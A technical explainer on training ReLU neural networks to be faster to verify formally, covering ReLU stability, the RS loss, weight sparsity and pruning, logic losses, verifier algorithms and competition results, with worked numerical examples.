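# Training neural networks to be easier to verify: stable ReLUs, sparse weights and logic losses

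## How a verifier decides a property, and what slows it down

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region, including inputs nobody has tested. The program that attempts the proof, called a verifier, often runs out of time before it reaches an answer. How often this happens depends on how the network was trained as well as on its size. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) therefore argued for co-design, which means training a network to meet a required property while also shaping it so that a verifier can prove this quickly.

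### Networks, regions and properties

A ReLU network is a sequence of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, the bias. The result, z, is called the pre-activation, and it passes through the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). When z is positive, the ReLU is on and outputs z; when z is negative, the ReLU is off and outputs zero. Everything else in the network is linear, so once it is fixed which ReLUs are on and which are off, the whole network becomes a single linear formula, which is easy to check over a region. Verification is hard because the on/off pattern changes from input to input.

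Most verifiers accept properties that combine a condition on the input with a condition on the output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) writes this as "for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", where f is the network. The standard example is robustness. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, whose images have 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Given one image of a 7, the input condition covers every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, say 0.1. These images form a small box in 784 dimensions. The output condition is that the network's score for "7" is higher than its score for every other digit. To check this, a verifier can subtract each other digit's score from the score for "7" and ask whether the smallest difference anywhere in the box is positive. *Clip-and-Verify*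 (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) states the general problem as showing that f(x) ≥ 0 for all x in the input region, where f includes any such subtraction. Properties can also concern inputs other than images. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, and one of its properties is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

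The same property can also be used in training as a logic loss, a number that is low when the network's output satisfies the property and grows as the output moves further into violation. For the property y ≥ 0, a simple choice is max(0, −y). *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual training objective, which is the ordinary prediction loss plus a weight λ times the logic loss at the worst input in an ε-box around each training example. A gradient search looks for that worst input, and the training step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss there. Translations from logic to loss differ mainly in the arithmetic they use for "and" and "or". If "and" becomes the larger of two losses, for instance, the smaller one has no effect on the weight update. Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) avoids this by using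 a smooth approximation of the maximum. Two older translations are DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics) and a measure taken from Signal Temporal Logic (STL). *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) calls a translation "sound" if a low loss guarantees the property, and "complete" if a network that meets the property always has a low loss. Even with a sound translation, a low training loss doesn't prove the property, because the gradient search tries only some of the points in the box and can miss the worst one.

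### The procedure on a network with three ReLUs

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(x − 3) − ReLU(2x).

The property to prove is y ≥ 0.

The verifier first computes pre-activation bounds, which are a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the value entering each ReLU, over all inputs in the region. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is on everywhere in the region, so the verifier can replace it with the identity function. If u is at most 0, the ReLU is off everywhere in the region, so the verifier can replace it with zero. In both cases the ReLU is called stable. If l is below 0 and u is above 0, the ReLU is unstable and neither replacement is valid.

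| ReLU | l | u | Status | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + 2) | 1 | 3 | stable, on | x + 2 |
| ReLU(x − 3) | −4 | −2 | stable, off | 0 |
| ReLU(2x) | −2 | 2 | unstable | none |

So on this region the network is y = x + 2 − ReLU(2x). The method that needs the least computation to bound y is interval arithmetic, which bounds each term separately and adds the results. The term x + 2 is at least 1 and ReLU(2x) is at most 2, so y ≥ −1. This does not prove the property, but it does not refute it either, because the bound uses x = −1 in one term and x = 1 in the other, and no single input can be both.

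A verifier can do better in two ways. The first is to relax the unstable ReLU, which means replacing it with a linear bound that keeps the proof sound. For a ReLU with pre-activation z between l and u, the line u(z − l)/(u − l) never lies below ReLU(z) on that range. With z = 2x, l = −2 and u = 2, the line is x + 1, so y ≥ x + 2 − (x + 1) = 1 and the property holds. The second is branching, which splits the query into two cases. When ReLU(2x) is off, x is in [−1, 0] and y = x + 2 ≥ 1. When it is on, x is in [0, 1] and y = 2 − x ≥ 1, so the property holds in both cases.

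Relaxation loses nothing here, because the smallest values of y occur at x = −1 and x = 1, where the line touches the ReLU. This is rare in a network with several layers, because the bounds on one layer feed into the bounds on the next and the slack accumulates. On MNIST networks, Xiao and colleagues found that plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs in the third layer by 128.5%, and a tighter variant by less than 36.8%. Whether a ReLU counts as unstable therefore depends on the bounding method as well as the network. Zhou and colleagues point out that loose bounds on the inner layers weaken the relaxation, so the verifier branches more deeply and takes longer.

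Verifiers for real networks repeat these moves in a loop, usually after a quick gradient search for a counterexample. The verifier bounds every pre-activation, removes the stable ReLUs, relaxes the unstable ones and computes a lower bound on the output. If that bound is above zero, the case is closed. Otherwise it picks an unstable ReLU, splits the case in two, and tightens the bounds in each half using the new constraint. A good split settles other ReLUs along the way. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, illustrate this with the function −ReLU(2a) + ReLU(a − b), where a lies in [−1, 1] and b in [0, 1], and ask whether it can fall to −0.5. Suppose the verifier splits ReLU(2a) first. In the "off" case a ≤ 0, which forces a − b ≤ 0, so the other ReLU is off as well, the output is 0, and that half of the search is finished. If the verifier starts with ReLU(a − b) instead, the "off"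 case says only that a ≤ b, which leaves ReLU(2a) undecided and requires another split. (The answer to the question is yes: a = 0.3 and b = 0.7 give −0.6.)

### Three verdicts

A query specifies a network, an input region, a property and a time limit, and it ends in one of three verdicts. Verified means that the verifier proved the property for every input in the region. Falsified means that it found a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property. Unknown means that the time ran out or the method had nothing further to try. Because the tools search for a violation, many report verified as "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) and falsified as "satisfiable" (SAT). The annual competition for these tools, VNN-COMP, gives 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, 0 for unknown and −150 for a wrong answer, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International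 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

The verified rate is the share of queries that the verifier proves within its time limit. It is a lower bound on the share for which the property is true, and Xiao and colleagues warn that a highly robust network can have a low verified rate if its queries time out. The attack accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a gradient search finds no violation, is an upper bound. When the verifier leaves queries undecided, the true share can lie anywhere between these bounds.

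This matters even for networks that researchers trained to be easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen contributed a set of such networks to the 2026 competition, including two classifiers for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and ran the strongest available verifier for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. The verifier proved the narrower network robust at ε = 2/255 on 66.04% of the images and timed out on 6.58%. For the wider network, it proved robustness on 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. Since the network may or may not be robust on the images that timed out, the true figure is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. The wider network may well be more robust, even though its verified rate is lower.

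### Why the time can explode

Each split doubles the number of cases. A network with k unstable ReLUs has up to 2^k on/off patterns over the region, about a million for k = 20 and about 10^30 for k = 100. Stable ReLUs don't add to this count, so Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of which need branching, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need it. The 2^k figure is an upper limit, because bounding closes most cases long before the verifier has listed every pattern. In the worst case, however, no known method avoids exponential growth, and there are good reasons to think none can.

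Verifying ReLU networks can be hard because they can encode logic puzzles. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a compact construction for 3-SAT, the classic hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of m clauses, each of the form "A or not B or C". Every variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Every literal (a variable or its negation) in a clause gets a ReLU that outputs a positive value once the literal's value passes 1/2, and a fourth ReLU per clause subtracts the surplus when more than one literal is true. At any true/false assignment, a satisfied clause contributes exactly 1/3 to the output and an unsatisfied clause contributes 0. Soltanalian proves that fractional inputs cannot produce a higher output than the best true/false assignment, so the maximum over the whole input box is (m −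 u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below m/3 would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which almost nobody believes is possible. All 4m ReLUs are unstable over the box; each literal's pre-activation, for example, runs from −1/2 to 1/2.

Soltanalian's main theorem shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, such networks can remain hard to verify even when their weights no longer line up exactly. If a small amount of random noise is added to every weight and bias, no verifier that is always correct can have a polynomial expected running time on all the resulting networks. The theorem concerns networks that an adversary picked before the noise was added, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. Training could therefore still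 produce networks that are easy to verify.

The number of unstable ReLUs matters less for networks with few inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives algorithms whose running time is roughly N raised to the power (ℓ − 1)d, where N is the size of the problem's description, ℓ the number of layers and d the number of inputs. For fixed depth and input dimension, this is polynomial in N, however many ReLUs are unstable. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so splitting the input region can be a sensible strategy. With 784 pixels as inputs, the exponent is too large for these algorithms to be practical, and the count of unstable ReLUs is a more useful guide to difficulty.

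### The verifiers in use

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is the most direct encoding. It describes the network with linear constraints, plus one yes/no variable a for each unstable ReLU. If z is the pre-activation, with bounds l and u, and r is the ReLU's output, the constraints are r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a and r ≤ z − l·(1 − a). Setting a = 1 forces r = z, and a = 0 forces r = 0. A general-purpose solver such as Gurobi then searches over the yes/no variables. If a may take fractional values, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, and the upper limit on r is the straight line from the three-ReLU example. Because l and u appear in the constraints, tighter bounds help the solver directly, and a stable ReLU needs no yes/no variable at all. Xiao and colleagues ran their 2018 experiments on a verifier of this kind. In 2026, MILP is used mainly as one component of a verifier, and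 the competition's winner uses it for smaller networks.

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solving combines logical search with a procedure for linear arithmetic. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes an early example, Reluplex. It finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, repairs any ReLU whose output does not match its input, and repeats. If the repairs keep cycling without reaching a solution, it splits a ReLU that needs repeated repair into its two linear cases. If neither case has a solution, the property cannot be violated. Marabou is a current SMT-based verifier. Swisa and Katz trained a reinforcement-learning policy to choose its splits on ACAS Xu, which cut average verification time by between 6% and 56% depending on the setting, a sign of how much the order of branching matters. Flinkow and colleagues chose Marabou to check their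 logic-loss networks because it accepts a more general class of properties than some other solvers. NeuralSAT, which is also SMT-based, adds clause learning, a technique from logic solvers that records which combinations of choices led to a contradiction so that the search can avoid them later. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that NeuralSAT came second that year. It came fourth in 2026.

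The leading approach is bound propagation with branch and bound. The verifier carries linear bounds through the network layer by layer. Because these bounds are expressed in terms of the input, they preserve dependencies that interval arithmetic discards, such as two terms depending on the same x. Over a box with centre c and half-width ε, the smallest value of a linear function with weights a₁, a₂, … and constant b is its value at c minus ε times the sum of the |aᵢ|. Computing this takes a few matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor can do for thousands of cases at once. The tool α,β-CROWN works this way and won in 2025 and 2026. Fully re-bounding the inner layers after each split is slow; Zhou and colleagues mention a network where it can take 10 seconds per case, compared with 0.3 seconds for a faster update. Their update, now part of α,β-CROWN, cut the number of cases by up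 to 96% on some benchmarks. Other tools, including PyRAT (third in 2026), pass geometric shapes through the layers to enclose all possible outputs, and several of these tools also branch.

How much of the work does branching do? The 2026 competition included a useful baseline, SuperSimple, which runs a gradient search for counterexamples, then bound propagation, and never branches. On the main track of 3,373 queries it found 1,007 counterexamples, against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but it proved only 544 properties, against 1,982. So finding violations is mostly the easy part, and most of the proofs required something more than one pass of bounding. The comparison is a bit unfair to the baseline, which ran without a graphics processor, and the authors of several benchmarks had deliberately removed queries that simple bound propagation could settle. It also produced 14 answers that the organisers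 counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. (NeuralSAT had 94 of these and α,β-CROWN had one, which is worth remembering when a result rests on a single tool.)

### What training can change

The most direct way to speed up verification is to reduce the number of unstable ReLUs. Training can do this by pushing pre-activation bounds away from zero, for instance with the penalty that Xiao and colleagues call the RS loss. Each ReLU that becomes stable removes a potential split, so the verifier reaches a verdict sooner, whether the property is true or false. For example, replacing ReLU(2x) with ReLU(2x + 2) in the three-ReLU network makes that pre-activation run from 0 to 4, so no ReLU is unstable and the output is exactly y = −x. The verifier then immediately finds that the property is false, because x = 1 gives y = −1.

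A network can also become harder to verify without any change to the function it computes. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark tool, ReluSplitter, that takes a network and a property and makes this happen by destabilising some of the stable ReLUs. One can do something similar by hand. On the region in the example, ReLU(x + 2) equals x + 2, which also equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 2. Substituting this last expression leaves the output on that region unchanged, but the network now has three unstable ReLUs instead of one, and the best lower bound from linear relaxation drops from 1 to 0.5. If the property had been y ≥ 0.8, a verifier without branching would have proved it for the original network and returned unknown for the rewritten one.

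Weight sparsity, the share of weights that are exactly zero, is a separate way to speed up verification. Xiao and colleagues attribute its effect to the underlying MILP and linear programming solvers, which run faster on constraints with fewer variables. Removing or shrinking weights also narrows the pre-activation bounds, because by the box formula above, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on a linear function is 2ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Some ReLUs may then become stable. A verifier that multiplies dense matrices on a graphics processor probably gains little from the zeros themselves, but it still benefits from the narrower bounds.

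The remaining factor is the margin, the distance by which the property holds. A relaxation proves a property when its slack is smaller than the margin, so a wide margin can make up for loose bounds. If we add 1 to the output of the original example, the interval bound rises from −1 to 0, and interval bounds alone prove y ≥ 0 without any branching, even though ReLU(2x) is still unstable and the weights are the same. Logic losses and adversarial training (training on the worst inputs that a gradient search finds) both target the margin. Of the factors, the margin is the most closely tied to whether the property is true, since a large enough increase turns a violation into a satisfied property. But training can also widen the margin on inputs where the property already held, which raises the verified rate without increasing the number of inputs on which the property is true.

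## Making the weights sparse or small

Four common procedures make a network's weights sparse or small. An L1 penalty adds a small constant times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training loss. It pushes every weight toward zero at the same rate, however small the weight already is, so weights that don't help reduce the prediction loss end up very close to zero. Weight decay (an L2 penalty) uses the sum of the squares instead. It shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so large weights shrink a lot, small ones barely change, and almost none reach exactly zero.

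Threshold pruning sets every weight below some cutoff to zero after training. Xiao and colleagues combined it with an L1 penalty. They set the penalty's constant to 2 × 10⁻⁵ on MNIST and 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10, the highest values they found that did not hurt test accuracy, and then zeroed all weights smaller than 0.001. Pruning complements the penalty because gradient training with an L1 penalty tends to leave unneeded weights tiny rather than exactly zero.

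Gradual magnitude pruning makes networks much sparser. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) started from a dense network, zeroed a share of the smallest weights, retrained the rest to make up for the loss, and repeated these steps until 80% of the weights were zero. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) used several verifiers to test a simpler version that zeroes the whole target share at once and then retrains.

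### Zeros and small weights help in different ways

A verifier that relies on linear programs writes each pre-activation as a constraint, z = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + b, where the r's are the outputs of the previous layer. If w₁ is zero, one term drops out. The variable r₁ usually stays in the problem because other ReLUs in the same layer still use it. It disappears only when all the weights into or out of its ReLU are zero. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports an early experiment with setting tiny weights to zero, which should make the MILP smaller and also narrow the range of its coefficients, avoiding numerical trouble in the solver. Test error rose little until the fraction of weights set to zero passed 0.8.

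Smaller weights tighten the bounds on a ReLU's input, which can make the ReLU stable. For a ReLU in the first layer, let z₀ be the pre-activation at the centre of the ε-box and S the sum of the absolute values of the incoming weights. The bounds are z₀ − εS and z₀ + εS, so the ReLU is stable exactly when |z₀| ≥ εS. For example, with z₀ = 0.5, S = 8 and ε = 0.1, the range is −0.3 to 1.3 and the ReLU is unstable. If training reduces S to 4 without changing z₀, the range becomes 0.1 to 0.9 and the ReLU is stable.

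Whether a ReLU is stable depends on the size of S relative to z₀. Halving all the weights and the bias in this example would give a range of −0.15 to 0.65, so the ReLU would still be unstable. Such rescaling need not change the network's function. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) point out in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* that, in a network with one hidden layer, dividing a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the output unchanged. A penalty can therefore shrink the weights in one layer without making any ReLU stable.

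The same condition suggests that magnitude pruning is a rather weak way to tighten bounds, because it removes the weights that contribute least to S. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the smallest 10% make up less than 1% of S, and the smallest half about 20%. Removing most of S takes heavy pruning, such as 90% of the weights (about 74% of S), and retraining can then make the surviving weights grow.

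Verifiers built on MILP or SMT should benefit from both effects, and bound propagation on a GPU should benefit mainly from a smaller S. Weight decay should help only through its effect on the bounds. It may also help methods that approximate a neural controller by sampling its outputs. In *T4V*, Lin, Ivanov and colleagues suggest an L2 penalty for these methods because it tends to lower the network's Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. A network with a lower constant needs fewer samples.

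### How much L1 and pruning gained on MNIST

Xiao and colleagues added these steps one at a time to an adversarially trained MNIST classifier and verified each resulting network at ε = 0.1 with a MILP verifier.

| | Adversarial training | + L1 penalty | + pruning below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images verified | first 100 | all 10,000 | all 10,000 |
| Time limit per image | 3,600 s | 120 s | 120 s |
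| Test accuracy | 99.17% | 99.00% | 98.99% |
| Attack accuracy | 95.04% | 95.25% | 95.38% |
| Verified rate | 19.00% | 82.17% | 89.13% |
| Unstable ReLUs per image | 1,517.9 | 505.3 | 502.7 |
| Average solve time | 2,970.43 s | 21.99 s | 11.71 s |
| Average build time | 650.93 s | 79.13 s | 19.30 s |

The first network had a different time limit and a much smaller sample, so its numbers don't compare directly with the other two. The longer limit favours the first network on verified rate, which makes the rise from 19% to 82% more impressive, although 19% is a rough estimate from 100 images. But the longer limit also inflates the first network's average solve time, because each query that timed out is counted at the full limit. The verifier proved 19 of the 100 images and refuted 4, so 77 timed out, and these contribute 2,772 of the 2,970 seconds in the average. Under a 120-second limit the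 average could not have exceeded 120 seconds, so the table does not show a 135-fold speedup from the L1 penalty.

Xiao and colleagues credit sparsity for the gain from the L1 penalty, but the number of unstable ReLUs also fell by two thirds, which probably accounts for much of it. The pruning step is a better test of sparsity alone, because it left the number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged. It still nearly halved the average solve time and cut the build time by a factor of four, so zero weights help a MILP verifier even when they don't stabilise any ReLUs. The build step is where this verifier computes its pre-activation bounds, by solving many linear programs.

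Attack accuracy barely changed across the three networks, while the verified rate rose by 70 percentage points. We would expect this if the networks were about equally robust and the verifier just finished more often. Accuracy fell by 0.18 points in total.

### Where weight pruning fails to help

Guidotti and colleagues tested pruned MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) classifiers with three verifiers: Marabou, the MILP-based MIPVerify, and ERAN, which combines bound propagation with a MILP solver. Each query had a 600-second limit and a radius of 0.1. The researchers picked images on which a gradient attack had the same outcome for every variant of the network, which reduces the risk that a change in robustness is mistaken for a change in speed. The table gives the number of queries that each tool decided on the smaller MNIST network, which has 112 hidden ReLUs, and ERAN's average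 time when it used only bound propagation.

| Weights pruned | Marabou (of 19) | MIPVerify (of 20) | ERAN (of 20) | ERAN, bounds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.12 s |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 s |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.68 s |
| 90% | 8 | 5 | 14 | 0.23 s |

Bound propagation time fell roughly in line with the number of weights left, so this implementation did benefit from zeros. The two tools that depend entirely on constraint solving gained nothing until the network had lost 90% of its weights. On a network with twice as many ReLUs, MIPVerify and ERAN decided no queries even after 90% pruning, though Marabou decided nine. Guidotti and colleagues' explanation is that weight pruning mostly removes arithmetic and leaves the number of variables and constraints unchanged. Removing whole ReLUs worked much better. At the strongest setting on the smaller network, Marabou decided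 18 of 19 queries and ERAN decided all 20.

All the networks in these experiments, including the unpruned ones, were trained with ordinary weight decay of 10⁻⁴, a common setting. Decay at this strength was not enough on its own to make the MNIST networks practical to verify, since no tool decided a single query on the unpruned ones.

Heavy pruning caused two further problems. On some of the most heavily pruned or penalised networks, MIPVerify returned "not a number", and its developers confirmed that the sparse matrices were badly conditioned for the underlying solver, Gurobi. The researchers behind the 2017 experiment had hoped to reduce such numerical problems. Marabou sometimes stopped immediately and reported "unsatisfiable", which would normally count as a proof. Guidotti and colleagues again suspected numerical instability and counted all such cases as timeouts. An instant proof on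 a very sparse network therefore deserves a second check, ideally with another tool.

The other problem was that pruning could make networks less robust. On MNIST, 90% pruning left accuracy unchanged (98.2% for the smaller network) and slightly raised the share of images that survived a gradient attack, from 32.2% to 34.6%. On Fashion-MNIST, that share fell from 5.1% to 2.3%. Both Fashion-MNIST figures are low because the networks weren't trained to be robust, but they show that pruning can preserve accuracy and still make the robustness property false for more images.

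### A favourable case: networks with few inputs

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis got much larger gains with networks that classify an operating point of an electricity grid as safe or unsafe. A point is safe if the grid would survive the loss of any one of a set of lines. The smallest network has four inputs (two generators, one load and one wind farm) and three layers of 50 ReLUs. Pruning it to 80% sparsity lowered test accuracy from 98.3% to 97.8%. The verification task was to find the largest box around a given operating point in which the classification stays the same, and the average time for this fell from 5.5 seconds to 0.3. A harder query, covering the entire input space, went from 473 seconds to 2.1. For a 162-bus grid, with 17 inputs and four layers of 100 ReLUs, the solver found no answer for the dense network within 50 minutes but took only 22 seconds on the sparse one. The sparse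 network was also more accurate on test data, at 99.7% against 99.3%.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis attribute the speedup to a smaller number of yes/no variables, which seems to contradict Guidotti and colleagues. The number of inputs may explain the difference. The first layer of the four-input network has 200 weights. If pruning affects all layers equally, 40 of these remain for 50 ReLUs, so at least ten ReLUs have no incoming weights. Their pre-activations are constants, so the verifier needs no yes/no variables for them. In the smaller MNIST network, a first-layer ReLU still has about 78 incoming weights on average after 90% pruning. Pruning weights at this level therefore effectively removes ReLUs when there are few inputs, and it would be risky to expect a twentyfold speedup on images.

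The sparse network is also a different classifier, so a proof about it doesn't apply to the dense one. In the query that took 473 seconds, the solver measured how far one can move from zero generation and load before the network first classifies a point as unsafe. The dense network's safe region ended slightly short of the true limit, while the sparse network's extended slightly beyond it. On the test set, the sparse network labelled 15 of 1,174 unsafe points as safe, compared with 11 for the dense one. Both differences are small, but they make the sparse network less safe for a grid operator to rely on.

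### Sparsifying a trained network by optimisation

Magnitude pruning selects weights by size alone, regardless of what they do. *VNN* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2023) instead chooses new weights for a trained network by solving a linear program for each layer in turn. The program minimises the sum of the absolute values of the layer's weights and biases, subject to three conditions on a set of validation inputs. Every ReLU must keep its on/off state, the layer's outputs must stay within a chosen tolerance of their old values, and the network must still predict the correct class (optionally by a set margin). Fixing the ReLU states makes all the conditions linear.

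The linear program can remove weights even when the tolerance is zero, as it was in most of the experiments, because there are few validation inputs. A first-layer ReLU in an MNIST network has 784 weights and a bias, and the program constrains its behaviour on only 200 images. A linear program of this kind always has an optimal solution with no more nonzero values than conditions, so at least 585 of the 785 numbers can be zero. With so few conditions, the main danger is that the new weights may fit the validation inputs and do worse elsewhere. The conditions apply only at the validation inputs, so despite the "hard robustness guarantees" promised in the paper's title, a verifier is still needed to prove anything about the boxes around them.

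On a network with five layers of 100 ReLUs, the procedure raised the share of test images that ERAN's bound propagation proved robust from 75.5% to 92% at radius 0.01, and from 13.5% to 74.5% at radius 0.02. The paper's claim of "up to 76 times more samples" appears to come from the same network at radius 0.03, where the number of images proved robust rose from 1 to 76 out of 200.

A property that bound propagation fails to prove may still be true, so Baninajjar and colleagues also ran Marabou, with a 600-second limit, on their smallest network (two layers of 50 ReLUs). They ran 1,800 queries, one for each of the nine wrong digits on each of 200 test images.

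| Verdict on the original network | Sparsified: verified | Sparsified: falsified | Sparsified: timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified (41) | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Falsified (805) | 269 | 275 | 261 |
| Timed out (954) | 927 | 0 | 27 |

The number of proofs rose from 41 to 1,237. For 269 of the new proofs, the property was false of the original network and is true of the sparsified one, so the network became more robust there. The other 927 come from queries that had timed out, and the table doesn't show whether the property became true or was already true and only became provable. I would not assume they were all true before, because Marabou had refuted 805 of the 846 queries it could decide on the original network, which suggests a fragile network (though counterexamples are often easier to find than proofs). This differs from the MNIST result of Xiao and colleagues, whose networks had already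 been adversarially trained and had less robustness left to gain.

Plain magnitude pruning did much worse in the same paper. Baninajjar and colleagues tested nine pruned versions of a network with seven layers of 200 ReLUs, removing 10% to 90% of the weights. The pruned networks kept their accuracy but were no easier to prove robust than the original. *Can pruning improve certified robustness of neural networks?* (2022) argues, by contrast, that pruning can help because bounds become tighter when a network has fewer parameters, but notes that most pruning methods reduce the number of unstable ReLUs only as a side effect, if at all.

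The optimisation can also reduce accuracy. Baninajjar and colleagues applied it to 23 networks that detect epileptic seizures, one per patient, and average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5%. Some patients had as few as 44 recordings, a fifth of which served as validation inputs, so an optimisation program might have had only about nine examples to constrain it. Magnitude pruning to a similar sparsity lowered accuracy to 68.4%. On heartbeat data, where each patient had at least 400 samples, the optimisation did not reduce accuracy. Raising the tolerance makes the network sparser but can also make it less accurate. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 ReLUs, accuracy was above 90% at tolerances of 0 and 0.1 but dropped to 80% at 0.3.

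Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, object that such optimisation takes a lot of computation, may not scale to large networks, and is limited by the network it starts from. They describe it as a MILP, which overstates the computation needed, since each layer requires only a linear program. On a laptop, the procedure took 40 seconds for the smallest MNIST network and 618 seconds for one with eight layers of 200 ReLUs. Still, the number of conditions grows with the number of ReLUs and the size of the validation set, and a larger validation set helps protect accuracy.

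### Giving the weights the same sign

Lin and colleagues change the signs of the weights to make interval arithmetic more accurate. Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −0.01 and 0.01. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ + 3x₂, and the next computes 5 times the first minus 3 times the second. The result is −4(x₁ + x₂), which lies between −0.08 and 0.08. Interval arithmetic bounds the two intermediate values separately, by ±0.02 and ±0.06, so it bounds the result by ±0.28. Lin and colleagues prove that this error vanishes in a chain of linear layers if all the weights within each layer have the same sign.

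However, removing the error this way doesn't by itself help to prove anything. If we replace the −3 in the example with +3, interval arithmetic still gives ±0.28, but the output becomes 14(x₁ + x₂), whose true range is also ±0.28. For a box of inputs, the width of the interval depends only on the absolute values of the weights, so flipping signs makes the bound exact by widening the true range to match the interval. A robustness query also subtracts one class score from another, which brings back mixed signs at the last step.

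A more plausible benefit of positive weights is that they make the stability condition |z₀| ≥ εS easier to meet. Pixel values are never negative, so the terms in z₀ add up without cancelling. If the bias is zero, z₀ equals S times a weighted average of the pixel values, and a first-layer ReLU is stable whenever that average is at least ε. But a network whose ReLUs are nearly all on is nearly linear, which limits what it can learn.

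In practice, Lin and colleagues encourage weights to be positive but don't require it. For each layer, they add to the loss 0.9 times the norm of the negative weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and 0.1 times the norm of the positive ones. After training, the negative weights were close to zero. On MNIST networks with two hidden layers, the share of images on which the verifier finished within 60 seconds rose to as much as 90%. Accuracy usually dropped somewhat, and it dropped more in a network with five layers. When the training loss already included a term for robustness, the share still rose, but accuracy and robustness both fell, and results for the five-layer network varied widely between random seeds.

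Lin and colleagues call an image "verified" whenever the verifier finishes, so their figure includes refutations and is not a verified rate. Because a fragile network is easy to refute, they used a gradient attack to check that robustness had not collapsed. The new term shrinks both positive and negative weights, while the networks without it had no weight penalty, so some of the gain may come from ordinary shrinkage. A control with equal penalties on both signs would show how much comes from treating the signs differently.

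## Penalising ReLUs that can switch on and off

Shrinking the weights can make ReLUs stable, but only as an unreliable side effect. A stability penalty targets the bounds directly. For each training image, the training program computes the bounds l and u for every ReLU over the ε-box around the image, then adds a term to the loss that is high for each ReLU whose bounds lie on opposite sides of zero.

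### From a sign test to the RS loss

A ReLU is stable when u and l have the same sign, so the product sign(u)·sign(l) is +1 for a stable ReLU and −1 for an unstable one. Maximising the sum of these products would minimise the number of unstable ReLUs, but gradient training can't do this. The sign function is flat except for a jump at zero, so its derivative is zero wherever it is defined, and the gradient can't be used to decide how to change the weights.

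Xiao and colleagues replaced the product with a smooth curve and reversed its sign, so that lower is better:

RS loss of one ReLU = −tanh(1 + u·l)

The tanh function is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1. The loss is close to −1 for a stable ReLU with a large positive u·l, and close to +1 for an unstable ReLU with a large negative u·l. The derivative of the loss with respect to u, −l·(1 − tanh²(1 + u·l)), determines how strongly training pushes on the upper bound.

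| u | l | Status | 1 + u·l | RS loss | Gradient with respect to u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | stable, on | 3 | −0.995 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | unstable | 0.75 | −0.635 | 0.30 |
| 1 | −1 | unstable | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −2 | unstable | −3 | 0.995 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −3 | unstable | −8 | 1.000 | 0.000001 |

At (0.5, −0.5) the gradient is 0.5 × (1 − 0.635²), or about 0.30. At (2, −2) it is 2 × (1 − 0.995²), or about 0.02. The second ReLU is further from being stable and has a much higher loss, but its gradient is only a fifteenth as large because the tanh curve has flattened out there. The same problem ruled out the sign function. The RS loss therefore acts on moderately unstable ReLUs and has little effect on very unstable ones. This could help if the network needs the very unstable ReLUs in both states, but it is a problem if most ReLUs start training with wide bounds, since the penalty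 then provides almost no gradient.

For a ReLU in the first layer, the bounds are z₀ ± εS, as before, so u·l = z₀² − ε²S². The loss therefore falls when S shrinks and also when z₀ moves away from zero in either direction. An L1 penalty falls only when S shrinks. In the earlier example with z₀ = 0.5 and S = 8, a gradient step raises z₀ and lowers S.

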